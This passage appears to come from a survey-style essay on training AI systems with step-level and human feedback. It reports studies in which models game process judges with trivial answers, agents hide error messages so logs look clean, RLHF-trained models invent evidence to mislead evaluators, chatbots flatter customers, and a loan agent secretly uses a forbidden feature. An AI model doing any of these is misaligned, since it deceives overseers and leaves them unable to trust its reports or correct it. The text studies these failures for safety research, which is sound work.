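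The model eventually began answering mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The judge reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't take into account that no solution follows. "Thank you." scores well because it contains no mistake. The researchers consider this failure inevitable with the current design of such judges.

They also saw a model put its whole solution into a single step. The training algorithm caused this by comparing each attempt with an average that penalised attempts with more steps. Changing the comparison fixed it, but the same behaviour appeared elsewhere for a different reason. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a judge trained on human labels with one trained without them. Models exploited both, but took longer to exploit the second. The researchers then trained a third judge on the solutions from the human-labelled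 set, using the second judge's labels. The trivial answers disappeared, but the model wrote its full solution as one long step instead.

Ordinary tests of a judge don't reveal these weaknesses. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually test whether a judge can find errors or rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Neither test shows what happens when a model searches for solutions that the judge overrates.

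### When the score rises and the accuracy doesn't

A more direct test is to train a model on the judge's scores and check whether the model's true accuracy rises with them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses this as one criterion for a robust judge.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on the product of a judge's step scores, using problems that the model had consistently failed. The judge's scores rose rapidly, but the share of correct answers stayed close to zero. That alone doesn't prove that the model was gaming the judge, because the problems were so hard that the share barely moved under the other training methods either.

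Scores from a second judge provide better evidence. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the judge used in training, but only 0.03 from a different process reward model. A model trained with VeriGate, which uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, averaged 0.20 from the training judge and 0.14 from the other. Both models were right less than 2% of the time. The first model had apparently learned to write what the training judge scored highly. Its solutions had neat, numbered steps that each looked plausible but led to wrong answers.

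The damage was much greater in a small model than in a larger one. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of its step scores, it solved 31% of the school problems in GSM8K, compared with 71% for a model trained on answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 92.0% and 92.3%. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two sizes and one training recipe aren't enough to establish that.

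### Repairing the scores

Some remedies change the scores themselves. *On Designing Effective RL Reward* proposes two, Clip and Delta. Clip caps step scores so that good steps get 0 and poor ones get a penalty. With a threshold of 0.9, the ten steps at 0.9 and the five at 0.95 would all get 0, so padding would gain nothing. But an extra step could then lower the total and never raise it, which again favours very short solutions. Delta rewards each step with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. As with potentials, the scores in the middle cancel, so the total can't keep growing with the number of steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes length penalties for individual steps, based on a model trained to estimate the judge's bias.

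Agrawal and colleagues measure VeriGate's scores against the average for all attempts at the same problem, as Golubev and colleagues do with outcome scores. If the model finds a style that raises every step's credit by 0.2 in every attempt, the average also rises by 0.2, so the style gives no advantage. But while the model is still discovering a trick, only some attempts use it, and those still score higher than the rest.

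The other approach is to keep an exact answer check in training. *Stop Summation* supplemented the step scores with correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This raised the average benchmark result from 49.3% to 53.3% and kept training stable. Agrawal and colleagues let the answer check overrule the step scores, using the product of step scores only for problems where every attempt failed. With this change, the small model's result on GSM8K recovered from 31% to 71%.

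VeriGate also suggests that adding scores doesn't always cause a collapse. It uses the same kind of sum that caused one in *Stop Summation*, but it did better with the sum than without it. Without the answer check, the version that added scores did worse, though it didn't collapse. The rule for combining scores seems to matter less when the judge has less influence over training.

### More information, more to exploit

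Each added judgement gives the model more information, but it may also contain a mistake the model can exploit. Suppose a judge assesses 100 kinds of step and has an independent 1% chance of a serious blind spot for each. The chance that it has at least one is 63%. A blind spot for one kind of step may barely affect the judge's score on an accuracy test, but training can lead the model to take that kind of step all the time.

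Scoring more options also tends to inflate the top score. Suppose all options are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the top-scoring option will be rated about 0.12 too high if there are five options and about 0.32 too high if there are 1,000. But a larger set is also more likely to include a really good option, so scoring more can still be worthwhile, as it was when Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions.

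An outcome check has fewer places to go wrong, and a program that compares a number with the right answer can be exact. But a model can still exploit whatever the program doesn't check. In one *Stop Summation* run that combined answer checks with step scores at double weight, the model began writing long, highly repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried using a program that measured repetition to give such solutions a score of 0, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program couldn't detect.

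For mathematics, the best-supported choice is to use step scores for guidance and correct them with an exact check of the answer. This is much harder when step feedback is meant to approve the agent's methods, because if the judge misses a bad method that works, checking the outcome won't reveal the mistake. Random human checks, like those used to correct an AI judge's average score, could replace the answer key, but these experiments didn't test that.

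### Reasoning left unjudged on purpose

Gaming is also a reason to leave some of what a model does out of the feedback. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, and OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see that reasoning. OpenAI deliberately gives up this source of feedback so that people can keep using the reasoning as evidence of what the model is trying to do. The same risk complicates Demski's process-level feedback, in which trainers would judge patterns of thinking directly. If trainers can see a model's thinking only through its visible reasoning, judging that reasoning may make it less reliable as evidence.

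## When the judge cannot see what matters

Random human checks can correct an AI judge's scores, but only if the people checking them are right. If they all miss the same thing, their verdicts will be wrong in the same direction, however many actions they judge.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a judge who sees only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the judge reads the log of messages those commands produce. The agent can discard a command's error messages by adding a few characters to it, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

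### Two agents and a clean log

Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. One agent succeeds 60% of the time, and its log shows every failure. A second agent succeeds 50% of the time but discards its error messages, so its log always looks clean. The judge takes a clean log to mean a 95% chance of success and scores it 0.95. The first agent gets 0.95 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, for an average of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The second agent gets 0.95 every time, so the worse agent earns the higher reward in training.

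The judge may have been right to infer a 95% chance of success from a clean log for every agent they had seen before, because those agents left their errors in the log. But training on the judge's scores favours agents whose errors don't show up in it.

More judgements make the wrong choice more certain. After one attempt each, the open agent ties if it succeeds and is behind if it fails. After ten attempts each, it ties only if it has succeeded all ten times, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Scoring each command separately won't help if the judge sees only the log. Myopic optimisation won't help either, because an agent that hides an error collects the undeserved score in the same step.

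A judge who read the commands as well as the log might notice the extra characters and object to them. Step feedback can therefore help if it comes with a better view of each step. But Lang and colleagues expect people to see less of what happens as agents take on more complex work, partly because checking everything takes too long.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In Lang and colleagues' model, the judge considers every course of events that could have produced what they saw. The judge's score is the average value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Let *G* be an attempt's true value and *G*ₒ the judge's estimate. The overestimation error is *G*ₒ − *G* if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error is *G* − *G*ₒ if the estimate is too low and 0 otherwise.

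Averaged over a policy's attempts, these give a true value *J*, an apparent value *J*ₒ, an overestimation error *E*⁺ and an underestimation error *E*⁻, with

*J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

For the two agents, the numbers are:

| | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent | 0.60 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Agent that hides errors | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.95 |

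A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it has both a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value. The second agent clearly does. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true value, which means that it gives the judge a less pessimistic picture at the expense of the work. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week, leaving no time to plan the next one. (The second agent technically meets this definition too, but only because it has fewer successes for the judge to underrate.)

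Lang and colleagues prove that training must produce at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy, if:

- the same situation always looks the same to the judge;
- the judge compares attempts by their apparent value, choosing the better-looking one more often as the gap grows;
- training has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy with the highest apparent value;
- that policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest apparent value.

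The trained policy has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* than the best policy, so by the equation above, its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. Either its *E*⁺ is higher, which together with the higher *J*ₒ is deceptive inflation, or its *E*⁻ is lower, which together with the lower *J* is overjustification.

The last condition matters because a judge can be wrong without doing any damage. If the judge overrates every policy by the same amount, training still finds the best one.

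### Why suspicion doesn't solve it

A judge that trusts clean logs less can create the opposite problem. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes having failures hidden.

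If CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average and an attempt that hides errors is worth 3. When the log shows the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. A judge who thinks these equally likely scores the log −2. A visible failure would score −4, so hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 on average, more than the 3.5 for an open attempt. The agent gains from hiding errors unless the judge is more than 83% sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

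Now suppose the judge is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failed installation, and CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point, but the judge would score that silent log −4.4. An open attempt averages −2.5, in both true value and the judge's score, so training teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

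In a similar example, a package prints nothing when it installs successfully. A trusting judge ends up with an agent that skips the installation and takes credit for it, while a distrustful judge ends up with one that fills the log with details the user doesn't want. These examples were confirmed only with simulated judges in very small tasks, which checks the algebra more than it shows how people would judge.

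### Asking the AI what happened

The agent usually has information that the judge lacks, so the judge might ask it whether the installation worked. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the best-rated one. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look perfect. But the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to forecast correctly what a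 tampered camera will show.

The trainers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
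- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases people are right, so the translator and the simulator give identical answers and no score can separate them, as with the rival rules inside the coding agent. When a theft is too clever for people to notice, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Labelling mistakes give the simulator the higher score, as they did for the coding agent's reward rule.

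Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent cameras but don't want to rely on them, since a sufficiently capable system might fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed, so one proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the many stories that fit the video, then answer according to that story. Its answers would change with the internal state without becoming any more honest.

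All of this concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that the direct translator might be easier to learn. They object that the judges' answers don't ensure that training will find it.

### When people can see but not understand

A judge can have all the evidence and still miss what matters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on a learned imitation of people's judgements. Some evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. Others had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

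For the questions, the researchers trained one model on judgements of similar answers and another on general preferences from a public chatbot site. For programming, they had no large set of human judgements, so they imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

Training made people approve the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely made the work more correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

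| Share of judgements that were wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators in the first row accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers they were shown, up from 41.0%. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better.

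The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. This is better evidence than experiments that deliberately rewarded deception, because nobody had set out to train a misleading model. However, Wen and colleagues used small models of 7 billion parameters and gave evaluators strict time limits, so the size of the effect may be different for current models or for experts with more time.

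When models exploited learned scores with "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", a person could easily see that the scores were wrong. Here the exploit fooled the people checking the answers, so more checks of the same quality would have approved more wrong answers.

### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

If trainers know how a judge misreads the evidence, they can try to correct for it. In the example with the two agents, suppose they know that the judge scores a clean log 0.95 because the judge believes it means a 95% chance of success. They can infer that the judge values a success at 1 and score the agents at 0.6 and 0.5. But they learn only what the judge wants this way, and the training algorithm still needs information about which installations worked.

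Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea for judges who think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. Let *λₖ* be how strongly feature *k* is really present in an attempt, *εₖ* how strongly the judge believes it is, and *Rₖ* how much the judge values it. Then

true value = Σ *λₖRₖ*

judge's score = Σ *εₖRₖ*

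Trainers who know the *ε*'s can use the judge's scores to solve for the *R*'s, then combine these with the *λ*'s to get the true value.

Complete feedback fails if the judge never notices one of the features. Suppose the judge scores four pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. The judge then believes the strength of "security hole" is 0 in all four, so the scores are compatible with any value for that feature, including a positive one, and a trainer could end up rewarding security holes.

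One more example can fix this. If the judge gives a score of 1 to valid code that seems to have no other notable features, and −9 to similar code with a hole they do notice, a hole must be worth −10. The trainer can then change the score of the code with the overlooked hole from 1 to −9. The judge is still wrong about that code, but the error no longer matters.

Lang and Forré call a model of the judge's beliefs complete when no such ambiguity remains, which is a different sense of the word from complete feedback. The model is complete if the true feature strengths of every possible attempt can be written as a weighted sum, with negative weights allowed, of the feature strengths the judge believed they saw in the examples. If the trainers know nothing in advance about the judge's values, this condition is also necessary. Meeting it requires varied enough examples, and even scores for every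 action can fail to meet it if the judge overlooks the same feature each time.

In the software example, correcting for the judge's beliefs produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the feedback couldn't fully determine how much the judge would dislike the suppression. The correction can tolerate small errors in the trainers' model of the judge, but only when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity.

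The main obstacle is getting that model. Nobody knows which features a person uses, let alone how strongly each is really present in an attempt that people can't understand. Lang and Forré therefore allow the trainers to use a richer model, as long as it is complete and can represent every combination of values and judgements that the true one can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this. It would work only if those representations contain the facts people care about, in a form that translates simply into human concepts.

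### Helping the judge

Another approach is to help the judge see the work more clearly. An AI critic can point out flaws, or two AI systems can debate opposing answers. This seems particularly useful when information is hidden from the judge, since a critic with access to the full record could quote the command that discarded the errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that earlier experiments found clear benefits from debate when only the debaters could read a passage, and weaker benefits when the judge could read it too.

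One study tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, compared with giving the judge only the first model's defence. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as without the critic.

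The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without verifying them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

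Results with human judges are mixed as well. In two studies, *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple ways of helping people judge answers in fields they knew little about, and found no overall advantage over a highly accurate model working alone or a person who simply consulted it. By contrast, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that people did better when they critiqued an AI's answers than when they solved the problems themselves. On a set of math exam questions, a small model got 46% right, while people reached 53% when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they critiqued the critiques.

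The largest and most recent of these human experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected 507 decisions from people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI instead argued for an assigned answer, which might be false.

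A judge who chooses correctly between two options 57.6% of the time is still a poor source of training scores. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant. A weighted vote among several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

People can't judge every action, so it matters whether AI judges benefit from debate too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested gained little in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges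 didn't significantly help.

Debate assumes that a true claim is easier to defend to the judge than a false one. When Carro and colleagues had groups of similar AI judges discuss their verdicts, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

Most of these experiments also used models that had not been trained to persuade the judge. Such training could teach debaters to exploit the judge's blind spots, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Carro and colleagues describe two early attempts at this training from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training with an AI judge.

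## When every step is approved and the result is still bad

Suppose critics, debates and better cameras have worked, so the judge is honest, sees everything the agent does and understands each step. The agent can still reach a bad result through steps the judge approved, because steps interact and some of their effects come later.

### Two repairs that are worse than one

Suppose the invoice program charges tax twice because two functions add it, one when it applies the discount and the other when it prints the total. Deleting the tax from just one of the functions solves the customer's problem, which is worth 1. Deleting it from both means the company collects no tax on these invoices, which is worth −10. Leaving the program alone is worth 0.

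A judge who gives each deletion a fixed score can't express that either deletion is good alone but the two are bad together. Either deletion alone is a repair worth 1, so the judge must score each at 1, and the two together then score 2 instead of −10.

Adding scores for leaving a function alone doesn't help. With separate scores, the total for both deletions plus the total for neither must equal the sum of the totals for the two single repairs, because each side contains the same four scores. But here the first sum is −10 + 0 = −10, and the second is 1 + 1 = 2. Separate scores can't even rank the outcomes correctly, since each deletion would need a positive score to beat doing nothing, and two positive scores can't add up to less than zero.

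The judge could give the first deletion 1 point and the second −1. An agent that maximised the total would then delete the tax in one place, as it should. But if it couldn't edit the first function, it would refuse to delete the tax from the second, even though that would be the only repair available.

A score that takes the history into account solves the problem. Each deletion earns 1 if the other function still adds the tax, and −11 if it doesn't. A single deletion then scores 1, and both together score 1 − 11 = −10.

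The same method works for any task. Let *V*(*h*) be the value of a history *h*, meaning everything the agent has done so far, and let the empty history have a value of 0. Each action then scores

*V*(history after the action) − *V*(history before it)

and over an attempt the values in the middle cancel, as potentials do, leaving the value of the complete history. Any total can therefore be written as a sum of step scores, as long as each score may depend on everything that came before.

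The −11 penalty goes to whichever deletion comes second, although both contribute equally to the harm. It therefore doesn't measure blame well, but it is still useful for guiding the agent, which should have stopped after the first deletion. It also works with myopic training, because it falls on the step that does the damage.

### How many histories there are

With five options at each of 20 steps, a judge who scores each choice separately has only 100 scores to give. A judge who also considers how choices interact has 4,750 pairs to assess, and 142,500 combinations of three. With *K* options at each of *H* steps, there are *K*^*H* complete histories (in this example, the 95 trillion sequences from before), and complete feedback would have to cover all of them.

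In practice, the judge scores only histories that occur, and the agent has to generalise to the rest. This is easier if the current situation shows everything that matters. The code shows whether the other function still adds the tax, so a judge who reads the code doesn't need to know who changed it or when.

Other combinations leave no such trace. A company might let an agent file a rival's confidential price list for its lawyers, or let it set the company's own prices, but it shouldn't let the same agent do both. A judge who examines only the new prices can't tell whether the agent used the list.

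Rare combinations also give the agent little to learn from. If two actions occur independently, each in one attempt in 1,000, they occur together in about one in a million. Over a million attempts, a judge might approve each action about 1,000 times and see the harmful combination once.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the judge to see the history of the attempt, which also helps with careless approvals. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the judge approves a click on the menu by mistake, the judge can approve going back at the next step and is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. This only works for mistakes the agent can undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a shift towards assessing whole sequences of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

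### Approval is only as good as the forecast

The judge can give the second deletion −11 only if they know what it will do. In longer tasks, the value of a history depends on events that haven't happened yet, so the judge has to forecast them.

Small errors in these forecasts can add up. Suppose the judge's approval of each option is always within *e* of the result the agent could expect if it acted as well as possible afterwards. If the judge overrates a bad option by *e* and underrates the best one by *e*, the agent may choose an option that is up to 2*e* worse. Over *H* steps, the total loss can reach 2*eH*. If results are scored from 0 to 1, forecasts that are never wrong by more than 0.02 can therefore lower the result by as much as 0.8 over 20 steps. Random errors would usually do much less damage, but a judge who consistently favours one kind of step could come closer to this worst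 case.

AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is the standard example of a good action that a judge would reject. Suppose the judge rates a conventional move at 0.5 and the surprising one at 0.3, but the surprising move would win 60% of games and the conventional one 50%. An agent that learned from results could try each move in 200 games and rank them correctly about 98% of the time. Even a million games wouldn't teach an agent trained with MONA that the judge was wrong, because who wins never affects its score.

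Farquhar and colleagues point out that in tasks where success is harder to define than in Go, a surprising plan with a high score might be a discovery, or it might exploit a fault in the score. People can't always tell which, and they may not realize they need to ask.

A judge can also approve an action whose harm is slow or distant. Suppose the coding agent's repair rounds the tax on every line of an invoice up to the next cent. This overcharges customers by about half a cent per line, so a judge who looks at one invoice may see nothing wrong. Over two million lines a year, the overcharges add up to about $10,000. A careful judge could work this out in advance, but many delayed harms depend on what other people do later and are much harder to foresee. If training leaves out results, customers' complaints will never lower the score for the rounding.

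### The dilemma about results

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) considers what a trainer gives up by leaving out results. Byrnes wrote it before the MONA paper appeared and later added "MONA" to the title. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that their method was the same idea.

In the version Byrnes discusses, the agent thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. People check a small fraction of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each verdict changes only the thinking that produced that proposal. His arguments for and against this setup amount to a dilemma, though he doesn't call it one.

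If trainers let results affect the score, they may reward behaviour they would have rejected. An agent might happen to gain a little more money or influence than it should, do its job better as a result, and receive a higher score. Training would then make this behaviour more common, and over many rounds the agent could become bolder and better at avoiding notice. Byrnes accepts that keeping results out of the score prevents this.

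If trainers keep results out of the reward, however, the agent can learn only what its judges can recognise as useful. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is designing an aeroplane and wants to ask a supplier how it heat-treats its bolts. This might be the right thing to ask, but a judge who hasn't worked on the design may not know that. Because the agent isn't rewarded for making the aeroplane better, the judge has to pick out the useful request from perhaps a million others that look equally sensible. To do that reliably, they might have to repeat much of the design work.

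Information gathering is particularly hard to evaluate because its value depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose an agent wants to spend $225 on a copy of a laser safety standard and says it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit. The judge can't tell whether the agent is really unsure, so training favours questions that seem useful to the judge, which may not be the ones that would help the agent.

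Byrnes thinks these losses would be severe for very capable systems, possibly so severe that a system trained this way couldn't do anything important. But he assumes a future AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime. He says the systems of 2023 might have lost nothing, or even gained, from this training, and he worried that his objections had good answers he hadn't found.

One possible answer is that the agent's behavior depends on the model's existing habits as well as the judge's score. A language model already tends to suggest useful steps before this training begins, so the judge may not have to find one good request among a million. For example, in the test-writing experiment, the MONA agent kept writing reasonably broad tests even though the judge ignored how much they covered. This answer is weaker for long training runs, which could replace the model's original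 habits with whatever scores best.

The agent could also give the judge some of the missing context by explaining its reasons. Byrnes expects such explanations to gradually become more manipulative, and even false where the judge can't check them. He still considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

One reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post suggested a compromise in which a weaker but more trusted model would make the decisions and learn from their results, while a stronger model would give advice and be rewarded only for the weaker one's approval. The objection was that a weaker model that learned from results would eventually accept any advice that worked, and would no longer restrain the stronger one. Training it only a little might preserve some restraint, but nobody in the discussion could guarantee how much.

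### Is the loss worth it?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives up excellent but incomprehensible plans. They think this is probably a good trade for systems far more capable than people.

A simple calculation shows when it would be. Suppose a surprising plan is worth *G* more than the best plan the judge understands, but there is a probability *q* that it exploits a fault in the score and causes a loss of *L*. Excluding such plans is worthwhile if

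*q* · *L* > (1 − *q*) · *G*

If a good surprise gains 10 points and a bad one loses 1,000, excluding surprising plans is worthwhile when more than about 1% of them are bad. For an agent that could do irreversible damage, the loss from a bad surprise, *L*, may be so large that excluding surprising plans justifies the lost performance even when *q*, the fraction of them that are bad, is very small. But nobody can measure *q* reliably if people can't tell good surprises from bad ones.

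The loss might also be smaller than the example of AlphaGo suggests, since a judge can approve plans they couldn't have made. The agent can also carry out familiar plans faster and on a larger scale than people can. A commenter on the post suggested that judges should prefer a series of steps they can follow to a single leap they can't, even if the leap is correct. An agent would then have a reason to break a new idea into understandable parts, although some good ideas may not divide this way.

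An agent can score lower because it avoids behaviour its designers wanted to prevent, not because it does worse work. In the loan experiment, the researchers constructed the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent was not supposed to use nationality. With ordinary training, it secretly used nationality and scored almost perfectly, while the MONA agent scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without it.

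That experiment had only two steps, so it doesn't test Byrnes's concern about long projects. To test it, researchers would need tasks where agents gather information over many steps, and a trustworthy measure of quality that isn't used in training. Farquhar and colleagues also call for more experiments on how much their method reduces performance.

### Letting the judge see what happened

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite remedy, showing the judge the consequences before asking for feedback. It studied chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and online courses. A person who rates such a chatbot immediately after a conversation is partly rating their own expectations, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating by making a bad product sound good.

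In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the details of three products, but the customer couldn't. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask questions before buying one of the products or none. Liang and colleagues defined the customer's true utility as follows:

- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1;
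- buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

If the cheapest suitable television costs $900, for example, a customer who pays $1,200 for another suitable one gets 0.75.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger language model played the customers and the judge. In one version, the judge compared two conversations without seeing their outcomes. In the other, the larger model also simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering whether the television really had 8K resolution, and the judge took this into account. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

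In the main shopping experiment, immediate feedback raised the customers' average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered their true utility to −0.71. With hindsight from simulated outcomes, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was +0.18. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

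Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They also chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
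| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so people couldn't tell from the conversations alone which chatbot was serving them better. This is good evidence that immediate approval can miss a large difference in quality. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model provided the training feedback and people only tested the finished chatbots. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots had generated their answers in advance.

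### Why an imperfect simulation can help

A simulated outcome is also a forecast, but it can be better than the judge's own because the chatbot can influence what the judge expects. If the chatbot claims that a television has 8K resolution, the judge is more likely to expect a satisfied customer. The simulator can ignore the chatbot's claims and use the product's actual details.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation are therefore less dangerous, as long as they don't depend on the chatbot's words. If the simulator wrongly believes that 10% of televisions are faulty, the chatbot can't change that belief by lying about the screen. They also tested replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Its simulations were less accurate, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, while with immediate feedback it was −0.71.

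The conversation still affects which product the customer buys, which is necessary for the chatbot to be useful. But if the chatbot persuades the customer to buy the wrong television, the customer's simulated disappointment counts against the chatbot.

### Which influence should trainers block?

Hindsight simulation prevents the chatbot from earning a high score by raising the judge's expectations, while MONA prevents the agent from earning one through its later effects on the world. The disagreement is about whether the agent can more easily corrupt the judge's forecast or the measured result.

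Farquhar and colleagues classify flattery as single-step reward hacking and, in response to the hindsight proposal, say they would rather reduce it by helping judges evaluate each action. They worry that feedback based on results would bring back multi-step hacks, as it did in the loan task.

Both sets of results can be right because the tasks differ. A television's resolution doesn't depend on the chatbot, so the simulator can check it independently. But the effects of a coding agent's work depend on code that the agent wrote, so the simulator has to run that code. The agent could learn to write a program that behaves well for as long as the simulation lasts, and so influence the results that were supposed to correct the judge.

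The two tasks also measured success differently. In the shopping task, the outcome the judge saw was close to what the customer wanted. In the loan task, the score for the final decision rewarded the use of nationality, so showing the judge that score gave the agent a reason to break the rules. Showing the judge the outcome corrects a bad forecast only if the outcome is a good measure of what people want.

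Feedback in hindsight therefore suits advice about facts that the adviser can't change, especially when the consequences appear soon and are easy to check. Feedback in foresight is better for agents that can interfere with the measurement or may reach a good result by unacceptable means.

Slow harms are difficult for both methods. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a judge can miss by seeing only the next *N* steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and *γ* again discounts later rewards, the consequences beyond that point can change the difference between two attempts by at most

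*γ*^(*N* + 1) / (1 − *γ*)

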